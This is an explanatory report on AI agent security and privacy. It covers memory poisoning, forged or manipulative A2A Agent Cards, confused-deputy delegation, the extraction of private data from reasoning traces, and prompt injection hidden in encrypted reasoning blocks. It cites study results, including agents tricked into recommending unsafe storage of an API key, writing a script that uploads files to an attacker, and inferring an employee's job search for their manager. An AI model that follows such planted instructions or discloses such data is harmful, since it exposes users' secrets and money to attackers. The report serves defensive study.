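In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up an untrusted code repository. The agent offered to install the required packages, and the user agreed. Packages from npm can run code during installation, and one of these overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. The package also changed a setting so that its own text entered the context before every prompt, and added a command to switch automatic memory back on if the user had turned it off. When the researchers then asked where to keep an API key (a password for programs), the agent recommended writing it into the shared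 source code and gave no warning.

Anthropic removed these memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is a reasonable point about the flaw's severity, because an attacker who can run code on a developer's computer can already steal files. Poisoning the memory mainly made the attack longer-lasting and harder to notice.

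Exploiting a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, required less access. According to Spring's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026), a malicious user could write input that the application stored in its conversation memory and the model later misinterpreted. Spring rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6.

O'Flaherty (2026) reported in November, in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning but attackers were not yet using it widely. Some people may have begun using it, since Yang and colleagues cite a February Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit.

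### How one agent delegates to another

A company may divide the invoice work between an intake agent, which reads the mailbox, and a payments agent. Agents from different developers can work together through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes how A2A works. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its name, skills, address and any login requirements. An agent with work to delegate, called the orchestrator, fetches the cards of possible helpers and puts their descriptions into its context. Its model chooses a helper and sends the task, and the helper returns a result.

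A company's payments agent might receive the message "Pay Hartwell's invoice to the new account" from another of the company's agents. It does not see the fraudulent email that prompted the request. The sending agent has valid credentials, and its message appears where an employee's request normally would. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering".

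*MemPoison* (2026) offers some evidence, from ten agents, that false memories corrupt behaviour more often when they arrive through other agents or tools than when they arrive through the user's own input.

### Impersonation, false descriptions and borrowed authority

If agents accept messages without checking the sender, an outsider can pose as the intake agent. Dehghantanha lists weak authentication and an open message channel as the typical conditions for attacks between agents. With A2A, an attacker can also register a domain and publish a card for a fake agent, or break into a real provider's website and replace the card published there.

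A card can also be false even if its publisher is who it claims to be. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identify ten ways to manipulate a card, including hidden instructions, invented accuracy figures and skills the agent does not have. Another way is to advertise skills that each look harmless but together allow an action the orchestrator would have refused.

Delegation can also give an agent more power than its own permissions suggest. Let $P(b)$ be the permissions of agent $b$, and let $D(a)$ contain agent $a$ and every agent that its requests can reach, directly or through others. If every agent carries out the requests it receives, the authority available to $a$ is

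$$E(a) = \bigcup_{b \in D(a)} P(b)$$

The intake agent may have no permission to pay anyone, but it can cause a payment by asking the payments agent, which becomes a confused deputy. For the same reason, splitting the lethal trifecta between three agents does not remove the danger if they follow one another's instructions.

### The October 2026 study

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents built with the LangChain framework, a group chat built with the AutoGen framework, and a small hierarchy of agents built with A2A. The table shows the main results.

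| System | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent reading a web page | Hidden text telling it to change its behaviour or role | Succeeded in 90% and 98% of 50 runs |
| Same agent, told what not to do and how to respond instead | Same | 4% and 0% |
| Single agent that writes and runs code | False claim that a forbidden file is harmless | Read the file in 80% of five runs |
| Group chat of three agents | Request for a secret that one agent holds | One leak, which the others did not repeat |
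| A2A agent holding a secret key | Instruction to reveal the key | 0 of 5 runs, or 3 of 5 when repeated up to 15 times |
| A2A agent that reads files | Request for a settings file, described as safe | 5 of 5 runs, or 2 of 5 without the description |
| A2A orchestrator choosing a helper | More positive wording on one Agent Card | Chose that card about 98% of the time |

The A2A attacks show that an instruction can pass through an orchestrator and make a specialist agent break its rules. The study ran each attack only five times, on an early, small model (Llama 3 8B), so the percentages mean little. Five runs are too few to show, for instance, that describing the settings file as safe made a difference.

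The evidence on Agent Cards is stronger. Qiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini Pro on 106 requests to book plane tickets, with two cards offering the same service. The models chose the card with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. Pasting the same description into a card three times got it chosen in 89.6% of cases. These are also older models, but a dishonest provider can carry out the attack by writing a more flattering description, with no hidden instruction for a filter to catch.

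Perhaps few companies choose agents this way yet. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, but such a search misses agents on private networks.

### Demonstrated spread and projected cascades

Qiao and colleagues warn that one weakness could spread through a whole network of agents, but their results do not show this. They write that once one agent in the group chat broke its rules, others often followed. But every agent in those tests had received the hostile prompt, so they may simply have shared a weakness. In the test where only one agent knew the secret, the leak went no further.

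The evidence is better for spread within a single agent's memory. Yang and colleagues found that agents that had retrieved the poisoned instruction then wrote new memory entries containing it. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation, which shows that a message can change what its receiver does even without an attacker.

Larger cascades are mostly predictions. Habler warns that one poisoned memory might spread through an entire system, but Cisco's Claude Code demonstration reached only the projects on one computer. Whether a hostile message dies out depends on how many agents each affected agent contacts ($b$) and the chance that each of them passes the message on ($q$). The average number of newly affected agents is

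$$R = bq$$

If each agent contacts four others and $q$ is 20%, $R$ is 0.8 and an outbreak affects about five agents on average, including the first. If $q$ is 30%, $R$ is 1.2 and the message can keep spreading until no new agents remain. This assumes that agents respond independently, which is doubtful when they all run the same model. None of these studies measured $q$ in a working company system.

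### Defences for memory

The Hartwell fraud depends on the memory no longer being linked to its source. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its origin, a risk score and whether a user confirmed it. The system would hold contradictory memories for review and treat payment and bank details with extra caution. It would label the Hartwell note "unconfirmed, from an outside email" and send it to a person because it conflicts with the vendor record.

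The label has to survive when the agent summarises or combines memories. One cautious rule is to give a new memory $m$ the trust level of its least trusted source:

$$\text{trust}(m) = \min_{s \in S(m)} \text{trust}(s)$$

where $S(m)$ is the set of sources the agent used. The drawback is that one outside email can lower the rating of a long and otherwise reliable summary. Over time, most of the memory may end up marked as untrusted.

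A company can also keep a separate memory for each user or type of task. This would stop a poisoned note from one employee's session from appearing in another's, but it would do little against the Hartwell fraud, because the false note does its harm in the same kind of task that created it. Separation also prevents the agent from reusing what it learned from other users or tasks.

Expiry dates limit how long a false memory lasts. Companies can't rely on agents to forget by themselves, because an agent using Letta still followed the poisoned instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. A false memory can also survive in copies. When the improved text came back in Yang and colleagues' main test, it came at least partly from later copies in 37% to 63% of cases, depending on the memory system. A copy should therefore keep the original's expiry date, and an investigator who deletes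 a poisoned entry should also look for entries that came from it.

Instructions to the model are a weaker defence. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to write a system prompt that guards against false memories. The prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored them from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the prompt raised the rate to 64.6%. The same defence held the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so how well it works depends heavily on the model.

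### Why an authentic message can still be unsafe

Authentication prevents impersonation. The sender can digitally sign a message with a secret key, which lets the receiver check that the message came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it. A2A supports signed Agent Cards and standard login methods, but both are optional.

However, a signature does not prove that a message is true. If the intake agent accepts the fraudster's email as genuine, it will sign a request to pay the wrong account, and the signature will be valid. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can also sign a card full of false claims.

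The SecCard scanner checks the content of a card before the orchestrator uses it. With the best language model tested, it caught 97% of the manipulations added to real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a second set of artificial cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. The scanner's model also has to read the card, so an attacker can write instructions aimed at the scanner.

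A scanner for cards would not help with the request to pay Hartwell. The payments agent needs to verify that the intake agent is allowed to request this payment, and then get the account number from the vendor record, even if the message includes one.

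## Private data in reasoning traces

A reasoning model can write out a secret in full in its reasoning trace and then leave it out of its answer. Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent why a payment is late. The agent finds that the manager who approves large payments is on medical leave after an operation, and it replies that the payment is awaiting approval. But its reasoning trace contains the manager's name, the reason for her absence, and a note not to tell the supplier. Anyone who can read the trace can learn about the operation.

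### Why models write down what they withhold

When a reasoning model decides whether to share a private fact, it usually states the fact in its trace and then discusses it. It could leave the fact out. For example, a model replying to a supplier could note only that "the approver is away for a private reason." But the fact is already in the context, and developers have usually trained models to be discreet in their answers rather than in their traces.

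In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) labelled 100 reasoning traces that contained private data. In 74.8% of cases, the model simply recalled the data. For example, when asked for the user's age, it wrote the age down before considering whether to reveal it. The researchers compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. In another 16.5% of cases the model repeated several facts, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name. The labels describe only the text of the traces, so they can't establish what inside the model caused it.

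They also labelled 100 answers that leaked data, and found different causes. The most common, at 39.8%, was misjudging what the situation called for. In 10.9%, the model assumed sharing was acceptable because somebody had asked. Better judgement about disclosure could prevent these leaks but still leave the traces full of private data.

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gives an example from a simulated hospital portal, where a patient asked about another patient's social security number. The model, Apertus 8B, wrote the correct number in its reasoning, concluded that it must politely refuse, and did so.

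### Where a readable trace can travel

A trace labelled internal is not necessarily private. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that applications may show traces to users, write them to logs, display them on developers' dashboards or store them in analytics systems. The paper's conference abstract adds that traces can pass between an agent's components. The table shows how the invoice agent's trace could be exposed in these ways.

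| Destination | How the trace gets there | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| User's screen | The application displays reasoning beside the answer | The employee or supplier who asked |
| Application log | The harness records each step for debugging | Developers and administrators |
| Monitoring service | The application forwards its logs | Security staff and the service's operator |
| Support ticket | An employee pastes in the trace to report a fault | Support staff, perhaps at another company |
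| Another agent | The harness includes the trace when delegating a task | Users of that agent and readers of its logs |
| Later turn | The harness returns earlier reasoning to the context | Whoever receives the next answer |

A provider can close some of these routes by hiding the raw trace, but a company may want to keep others open so that it can audit its agents.

Every destination has its own access rules. If $A$ is the group allowed to see a fact in its original system and $R_i$ is the group that can read copy $i$ of the trace, the people who gain improper access are

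$$\left(\bigcup_i R_i\right) \setminus A$$

Suppose four personnel officers can see a manager's leave record, which mentions her operation. If a reasoning trace repeats that detail in an application log that 60 developers can read, it may reveal the operation to 60 more people. Deleting the log entry won't help much if a monitoring service has already copied it.

Otroshi Shahreza tested the last route in the table. The harness removed another person's record after the first reply but left the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. The user then asked what the model had found. Among conversations where the model had leaked data in its first reasoning trace but not in its answer, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. Five other models did so in 2 of 398 combined. The risk varies a lot between models, but a company that removes a record from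 the context should remove the old reasoning about it too.

### What *Leaky Thoughts* tested

Green and colleagues compared 13 models, eight of which were reasoning models. They created 20 fictional people, each with 26 personal details such as age, address and health conditions. For each person, they set eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and asked whether the model would share each detail. Sharing someone's age might be appropriate with a doctor but not with a restaurant. The test had $20 \times 26 \times 8 = 4{,}160$ items.

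The reasoning models had instructions to use placeholders in their traces, such as "<age>" for the actual age. Private data still appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, and the rate was close to 50% for six of the eight models. Placeholders appeared in fewer than 1% of most models' traces and in 5.4% of those from DeepSeek-R1, which used them most. These figures include details that were appropriate to share, so they measure how often the models failed to follow the instructions in their traces, not how often they disclosed data improperly.

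On the same questions, six of the eight reasoning models also leaked more in their answers than the ordinary model from the same family, by up to 27 percentage points. However, all eight shared more of the information that the task required.

A separate test, AgentDAM, had agents carry out tasks on simulated shopping, discussion and code-hosting websites, with up to ten actions per task. Seven of the eight reasoning models leaked less private data through their actions than their ordinary counterparts, though sometimes by only one point. Reasoning may therefore increase or reduce what an agent leaks through its actions. The evidence on traces is more consistent, since reasoning models wrote much longer traces than ordinary models prompted to think step by step, and put more private data in them.

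### The reasoning-budget trade-off

Green and colleagues then varied the number of reasoning tokens. They tested three models on 640 prompts, using three random seeds. Without intervention, the models wrote about 350 tokens on average. When a model began to end its reasoning early, the software replaced its stop marker with a phrase such as "But, wait". When the model reached the limit, the software inserted a sentence to end the reasoning.

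Raising the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens improved the privacy of answers by 9.85 percentage points but also increased the share of traces with private data by 12.35 points. The models withheld more information, including details the task required. Usefulness fell by 7.8 points for one model and 3.5 for another, and changed little for the third.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on who reads the traces. Let $r$ be the chance that a trace reaches someone who should not see it. If a leak does equal harm in either place, the larger budget changes the expected number of exposures per request by

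$$\Delta E = -0.0985 + 0.1235r$$

This is negative when $r$ is below about 0.80. Longer reasoning would reduce exposure for a company that deletes most traces unread, but increase it for one that sends every trace to a log open to people without permission to see the data. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a home address may do very different harm on a supplier's screen than in an engineer's log.

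The method also forced models to reconsider decisions they had already made, so a model that thinks longer because a task is difficult might behave differently. Later results suggest that the trade-off is not universal. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found that leakage in most models jumped as soon as reasoning was allowed and then stayed fairly level, but leakage in OpenAI's o3 rose from almost zero to 53% as its budget grew from 138 to 1,035 tokens. That study counted leaks in the trace and the answer together.

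### Spillover and extraction

Private data can move from the trace to the answer by accident. In one example from Green and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used a placeholder in its reasoning and refused to give the user's age. It then started reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41 before refusing a second time.

The researchers estimated how often this spillover occurs by searching answers for phrases that typically begin a trace, such as "Okay" or "I need to". On average, 5.55% of answers contained reasoning, and the highest rate for any one model was 26.4%. These figures include misplaced reasoning without private data, so the rate of accidental data leaks could be lower.

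To extract private data deliberately, the researchers appended an instruction telling the model to repeat its context from the point where its reasoning began. In 24.7% of cases on average, this attack obtained at least one private detail that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. The highest rate was 49.5%. These figures count only the additional data, so they don't measure the attack's total success rate.

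Hiding the trace from the user's screen does not prevent either problem. If the model writes reasoning into its answer, the application will display it. Software can check a reply for misplaced reasoning before sending it. Extraction is harder to catch because it is a form of prompt injection, and an attacker can ask for the output in a form the software doesn't recognise.

### Newer tests

*Leaky Thoughts* tested only open models available in 2025. Ahrend and colleagues tested six models, including two closed ones, o3 and Claude Opus. They gave each model 11 types of synthetic personal data, then asked for it either directly or with an instruction to reason step by step. The step-by-step instruction raised average leakage from 52.3% to 86.3%. Leakage rose from 16.8% to 63.7% for o3 and from 45.8% to 85.0% for Claude Opus.

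These prompts were direct requests for the personal data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an office agent would leak it during other work. The step-by-step prompt also called for a written list of steps, which may differ from the model's own reasoning. In 35% of attempts, o3 replied that it could not share its internal reasoning.

An agent can also reveal something private that none of its sources states. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give the example of an agent preparing an employee's expense report. A bank statement shows a restaurant bill, a calendar shows lunch with Jason M., and a contact list identifies him as a recruiter for a competitor. The employee has also looked up non-compete agreements. The agent concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to their manager.

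Their benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic tasks designed to make such an inference possible, and they later ran it on newer models. With reasoning on, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Qwen3-32B revealed the sensitive conclusion in 82.4% of traces and 81.4% of answers. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in answers by 8 percentage points. Of 4,000 pairs of traces and answers, 440 leaked only in the trace and 402 only in the answer, so a company that checked only traces or only answers would miss about a tenth of the cases.

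Otroshi Shahreza's tests from November 2026 cover direct copying of personal data into reasoning traces and answers. The system prompt contained three people's records and strictly prohibited sharing one person's data with another. Across Apertus v1.5, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected data only in the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers, but half of its replies exposed records in either the answer or the trace. The same combined figure for Gemma 4 31B was 3%, so a high rate is not inevitable. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks for any of them.

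Even a refusal can reveal what the model found while reasoning. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% where they did not. If half the people in the records had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability for a given person from 50% to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 75\%$$

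A filter looking for names and numbers would find nothing to remove from that refusal.

Evidence on the reasoning traces of the strongest closed models is scarce. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 leaked private data in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in another harness, OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked it in 45.0% of tasks in OpenAI's agent software. These figures cover whole tasks, not the reasoning trace alone. They suggest that current agents still have a privacy problem and that a model's result in one harness may not hold in another.

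### Redacting the trace

Redaction replaces private data after the model has written it. Green and colleagues redacted the reasoning trace before the model wrote its answer. Their software paused the model at the end of its reasoning, used another model to find personal data, and replaced each item with a placeholder. The original model then continued from the edited trace.

Answers became more private by 3.13 percentage points on average, but usefulness fell by 8.13 points. The privacy gain was small partly because the original data was still in the prompt. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, mostly relied on the prompt when it differed from the edited trace, and their answers became no more private.

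A company can avoid this effect on answers by redacting only the copy of the trace it stores. The model would finish its answer from the original trace, and the harness would redact the trace before logging it. This would not protect against spillover or extraction, and any service that received the trace before redaction would still have the private data.

Both versions depend on a detector. Ahrend and colleagues compared several, including rules that search for patterns such as the @ sign in an email address. They also used a risk-weighted score:

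$$F1_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k F1_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For each type of data $k$, $F1_k$ combines the share of leaks the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for low-risk data such as a job title, 3 for medium-risk data such as a phone number, and 9 for credit card and social security numbers.

| Detector | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|
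| Pattern rules | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple text classifier | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and other items | 56% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.74 |

On average, Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 was better at protecting high-risk data. Results also varied widely depending on which model generated the text. The Opus judge scored above 0.99 on output from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.256 on output from DeepSeek-R1, where simple rules did best with 0.637. Ahrend and colleagues think DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning may have reworded data in ways the detectors missed. A company should test the detector on traces from the model it uses before relying on redaction.

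### Training models to reason without personal data

A reasoning trace needs no redaction if the model never writes private details in it. Das and colleagues created 350 examples, mostly about medicine and finance, of questions with traces and answers that avoided exposing personal data. They trained five open models on these examples and compared the results with those from using a long prompt to instruct each model to replace personal data with placeholders and reason only with the placeholders.

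In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using a bulleted plan or the voice of Jack Sparrow. The training examples had no privacy content, but the researchers expected a model that could follow such instructions in its trace to follow a privacy rule there too. They used one set of trained adjustments to generate the trace and another to generate the answer.

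Puerto and colleagues also simulated perfect redaction by giving the software a list of every secret in the test. The table gives average changes, calculated from the published results for individual models.

| Method and test | Privacy gain | Task loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Redaction before the answer, Green and colleagues | 3.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Perfect redaction, Puerto and colleagues' password test | 53.8 points | 6.8 points |
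| Training to follow instructions, same password test | 21.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Training on private reasoning, Das and colleagues | 12.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Long privacy prompt, same test by Das and colleagues | 14.6 points | 1.3 points |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. The first row measures privacy in answers alone, while Puerto and colleagues' scores cover both traces and answers. On their password test, perfect redaction protected much more data than training did, but it also reduced usefulness more. Perfect redaction requires a complete list of secrets, which no real detector has, so its privacy gain is an upper limit on what real redaction could achieve.

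The averages understate the drawbacks of training. Puerto and colleagues' method reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by about 16 points on average. It also made the smallest model less private on the password test, although a model with 14 billion parameters improved by 51.9 points. A company would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own work, since protecting a supplier's address would not make up for miscalculating an invoice.

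Das and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate privacy and usefulness from 0 to 100. They conclude that stronger models respond better to prompts and weaker ones to training. But the ratings sometimes conflict with a direct count of personal data in the trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, the long prompt improved the privacy rating by 5.5 points even though the counted share of personal data rose slightly. Training reduced that share from 5% to almost zero. The published table also contains an error, since it shows one model's leakage falling by more than its starting value.

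This makes the case for prompting weaker than the ratings suggest. Green et al. and Otroshi Shahreza both checked traces for the private data itself and found that models largely ignored instructions to leave it out. The longer prompt may have worked better, but the rating doesn't show whether it did.

*SALT* (2025) describes a way to reduce leakage without retraining a model, by adjusting its internal activations while it reasons. It reports that the method worked on three open models with little effect on their usefulness. Customers who use a closed model through a provider's interface can't make these adjustments.

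### Withholding data from the model

A company can also keep unnecessary data out of the context. If the approval system sends the invoice agent only a notice that the manager is unavailable until 12 May, the model can't copy details of her operation into its trace, and the supplier would still receive the same answer. In the hospital test, software could have loaded only the logged-in patient's record, so the model would have had no other patient's number to repeat.

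Withholding a fact from the model protects it completely if the fact doesn't reach the model by any other route and the model can't infer it. This doesn't affect the task unless the task needs the fact, in which case it can make the task impossible. A payroll agent can't calculate sick pay without knowing which days a manager was absent, though it may not need to know why.

It is hard to separate the information an agent needs from protected information before the agent reads both. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) observes that an agent often receives necessary and protected content in a single read, after which both remain in its context. For example, a tool that returns a whole email thread gives the model every personal remark in it. Returning only the invoice number, amount and due date avoids this, but someone has to decide in advance which fields each task needs, and an unusual invoice may require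 another field.

The closest measured result comes from *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a system that plans who should receive which information before an agent acts. It reduced privacy failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, but also reduced usefulness by an amount that varied by model. Controlling where information goes is related to withholding it from the model but not the same, and the figures do not isolate the effect on reasoning traces.

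Withholding individual facts may not be enough when the agent can infer them by combining others. In the expense-report example, the agent needs the restaurant bill for the report, but it doesn't need the employee's search history. Blocking access to that history would remove one of the strongest clues to a job search, although the lunch with a recruiter might still suggest one.

For some data, the model needs only a reference, such as the invoice number it gives the payment tool described earlier. If no tool returns the vendor's account number to the model, the model can't copy it into the trace.

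## Hidden and encrypted reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer give customers the full reasoning of their models, so many companies now store traces they cannot read. If a provider encrypts the trace in which the invoice agent mentions the manager's surgery, the 60 developers who can open the application log will not learn about the surgery. But the company's privacy officer will not see the trace either, and may never discover that the log contains medical information.

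### Who controls the trace

A customer may receive a reasoning trace in full, as a summary, or as an encrypted block, a string of characters that only the provider's systems should be able to turn back into readable text. Providers often send a summary and an encrypted block together.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect it | Who can copy it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, open model on the company's own computers | The company | The company | The company |
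| Full trace, model run by a provider | The company and the provider | Both | Each can delete its own copies |
| Summary | The company can read the summary, and the provider can read the full trace | The company can copy only the summary | The company can delete the summary but not a trace the provider keeps |
| Encrypted block | In principle, only the provider | The company and anyone who receives the block | The company can delete its own copies but not those it has shared |

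A company that hosts an open model has the most control over the model's reasoning traces. It can search them for personal data and redact or delete them, but it also has to protect them itself.

Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn, which recent versions of the open model Qwen offer as a setting. This leaves less data to leak, but the model can't use its earlier reasoning on the next turn, and an auditor has no trace to examine.

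A summary is easier to read than a trace but may leave out important content. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared some summaries with traces they had recovered from encrypted blocks. For one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8's summary described working through the geometry step by step. In the recovered trace, however, the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, before any working. For another problem, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary covered only the end of the trace, which dealt with formatting the answer, and left out all the mathematics.

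The researchers came across these mismatches while studying something else, so the examples can't show how often summaries mislead. Even with full access to the reasoning, customers might not learn why a model acted. Some of the recovered GPT traces were so compressed and repetitive that a customer would struggle to follow them, and a readable trace may still be inaccurate.

### Why providers hide reasoning

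The main commercial reason for hiding reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. With the reasoning trace, a competitor can see how the model broke the problem down as well as its final answer.

Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a small model on GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts. The model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test, and 76.0% when the training data also included reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the answers and reasoning summaries. Genuine traces might help more, but the result suggests that publishing summaries reveals some of what providers want to protect.

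Providers also hide reasoning to limit access to harmful text. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but often avoid training the reasoning the same way, because a model might learn to hide its intentions from people monitoring it. In one test, Opus 4.8 discussed ways to steal cars in its reasoning trace, then gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft. A trace about weapons or hacking could do more damage.

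Customers object that the trace may contain their own data. Companies use data loss prevention software to search outgoing files for passwords and personal information, but it can't search an encrypted block. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* argues that providers protect their commercial interests by encrypting traces while shifting the risk of a leak onto customers, who can't read the traces to audit or redact them.

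This objection is strongest for data the customer supplied, such as a supplier's bank details, because a provider's interest in hiding its model's methods does not extend to that data. Methods and customer data are difficult to separate when they appear in the same sentence. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could at least tell customers when hidden reasoning contains personal information. They also suggest that providers stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which would let more people examine how models reason.

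### Why the customer has to store the block

When the invoice agent looks up a vendor, the harness sends the result to the provider in a new request. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue where it stopped, but the computer handling the new request may have no record of the first request.

The provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer, whose software returns it with later requests. The provider does this because keeping the reasoning between requests would take storage, and because many companies have zero data retention agreements, which forbid the provider from keeping their prompts and answers. Websites do something similar when they store encrypted session data in a visitor's browser.

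Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation both describe this pattern. OpenAI can return encrypted reasoning when a customer has turned storage off, and Anthropic tells developers to send Claude's reasoning blocks back with their signatures intact.

Providers had not published the details of their encryption by July 2026, but researchers' tests suggest a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data. It works like this:

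$$(C, T) = \text{Enc}_K(N, A, R)$$

The provider uses a secret key $K$ and a one-time number $N$ to encrypt the reasoning $R$ into ciphertext $C$. The associated data $A$, which can include the model's name and the identity of the key, stays readable, but the authentication tag $T$ covers both it and the ciphertext. When a block comes back, the provider checks the tag before decrypting it.

The method should provide confidentiality, because nobody without the key can read $C$. It should also provide integrity, because changing $C$, $N$ or $A$ makes the tag invalid. A customer therefore can't rewrite the model's reasoning so that the model acts as if it had already approved a payment. But these guarantees don't restrict who can send back an unaltered block, or in which conversation.

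Encryption also leaves the length of the reasoning visible. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes a small experiment in which a model held a secret it had been told not to reveal. Green made the model reason longer for one value than another, so he could infer the secret one bit at a time from the amount of reasoning or the response time. Better encryption of the blocks would not stop this.

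### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

Green also found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks in different sessions and from different accounts. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. When he sent the resulting block to a new session on another account, the number appeared there. He concluded that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. He could not find a reliable way to extract secrets, and called the result undramatic.

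Green reported his findings before publishing them in May 2026. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

In August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that someone who obtained another customer's encrypted block could recover its contents through the provider's own service, without breaking the encryption. This was possible because nothing tied a block to the session, user or model that produced it. A block's secrecy therefore depended on the least protected model that would accept it.

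Providers had some reason to let models use one another's blocks. A company may want an expensive model to plan how to settle a disputed invoice and a cheaper one to draft the letters, and the cheaper model needs the plan. In July, all the Gemini models tested accepted one another's blocks, and GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier GPT models. Claude models also accepted one another's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which no other Claude model could use. This exception suggests that a provider could restrict blocks by model. The need to share work between models doesn't explain why one customer's block should work in another customer's account.

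The researchers used 120 programming problems to test how complete the recovered text was. For most problems, its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. This is good evidence that little was missing, although the researchers had no original traces to compare it with word by word.

The fault also created a new route for prompt injection. An attacker could publish a record of an agent's work that included a block with hostile instructions. If someone else continued the work, their model would treat the instructions as its own earlier reasoning, and a filter that checks the visible text would not detect them. In one demonstration, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and it wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

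### What the public blocks contained

Developers often publish records of their agents' work so that others can reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 blocks from them. Two rounds of automated labelling found 367 different items of personal information and 182 different credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Together, that is

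$$\frac{367+182}{315{,}320} \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.7 \text{ items per 1,000 blocks}$$

This total includes benchmark sessions, some of which included an invented person's details for the model to use in its tasks. The table uses the researchers' detailed counts to show real users' sessions separately. The technical identifiers are mostly file paths.

| Type of item | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the reasoning |
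|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers and other items | 392 | 374 | 35 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Excluding benchmark sessions removes almost half of the personal information but less than a third of the credentials. Genuine users' blocks contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. The figure of 1.7 per 1,000 is based on all 315,320 blocks, including those from benchmark sessions, so it does not apply to genuine users alone.

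The rate per block also understates the risk of sharing a record. Only 0.3% of blocks contained a sensitive item, but sessions averaged 47 blocks, and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one such item.

The counts are approximate. The first labelling model flagged 27,165 blocks, but the second assessed only 6,950 of them, so the study may have missed some items. It may also have counted credentials that no longer worked, because the second model had instructions to include genuine-looking keys even if their owners had cancelled them. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

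Users could remove a password from the visible conversation but could not find it in the encrypted block. Their only safe option was to delete the whole block, but they had little reason to do so if they did not know what it contained. In some cases the secret had never appeared in the visible text, perhaps because the model had retrieved it from memory.

Asking the agent to clean the record could make matters worse. The model would reread the conversation, and its hidden reasoning would list the passwords to remove, putting them in a new block. A user could then check the visible text, find no passwords, and publish the record with the passwords still in the hidden reasoning.

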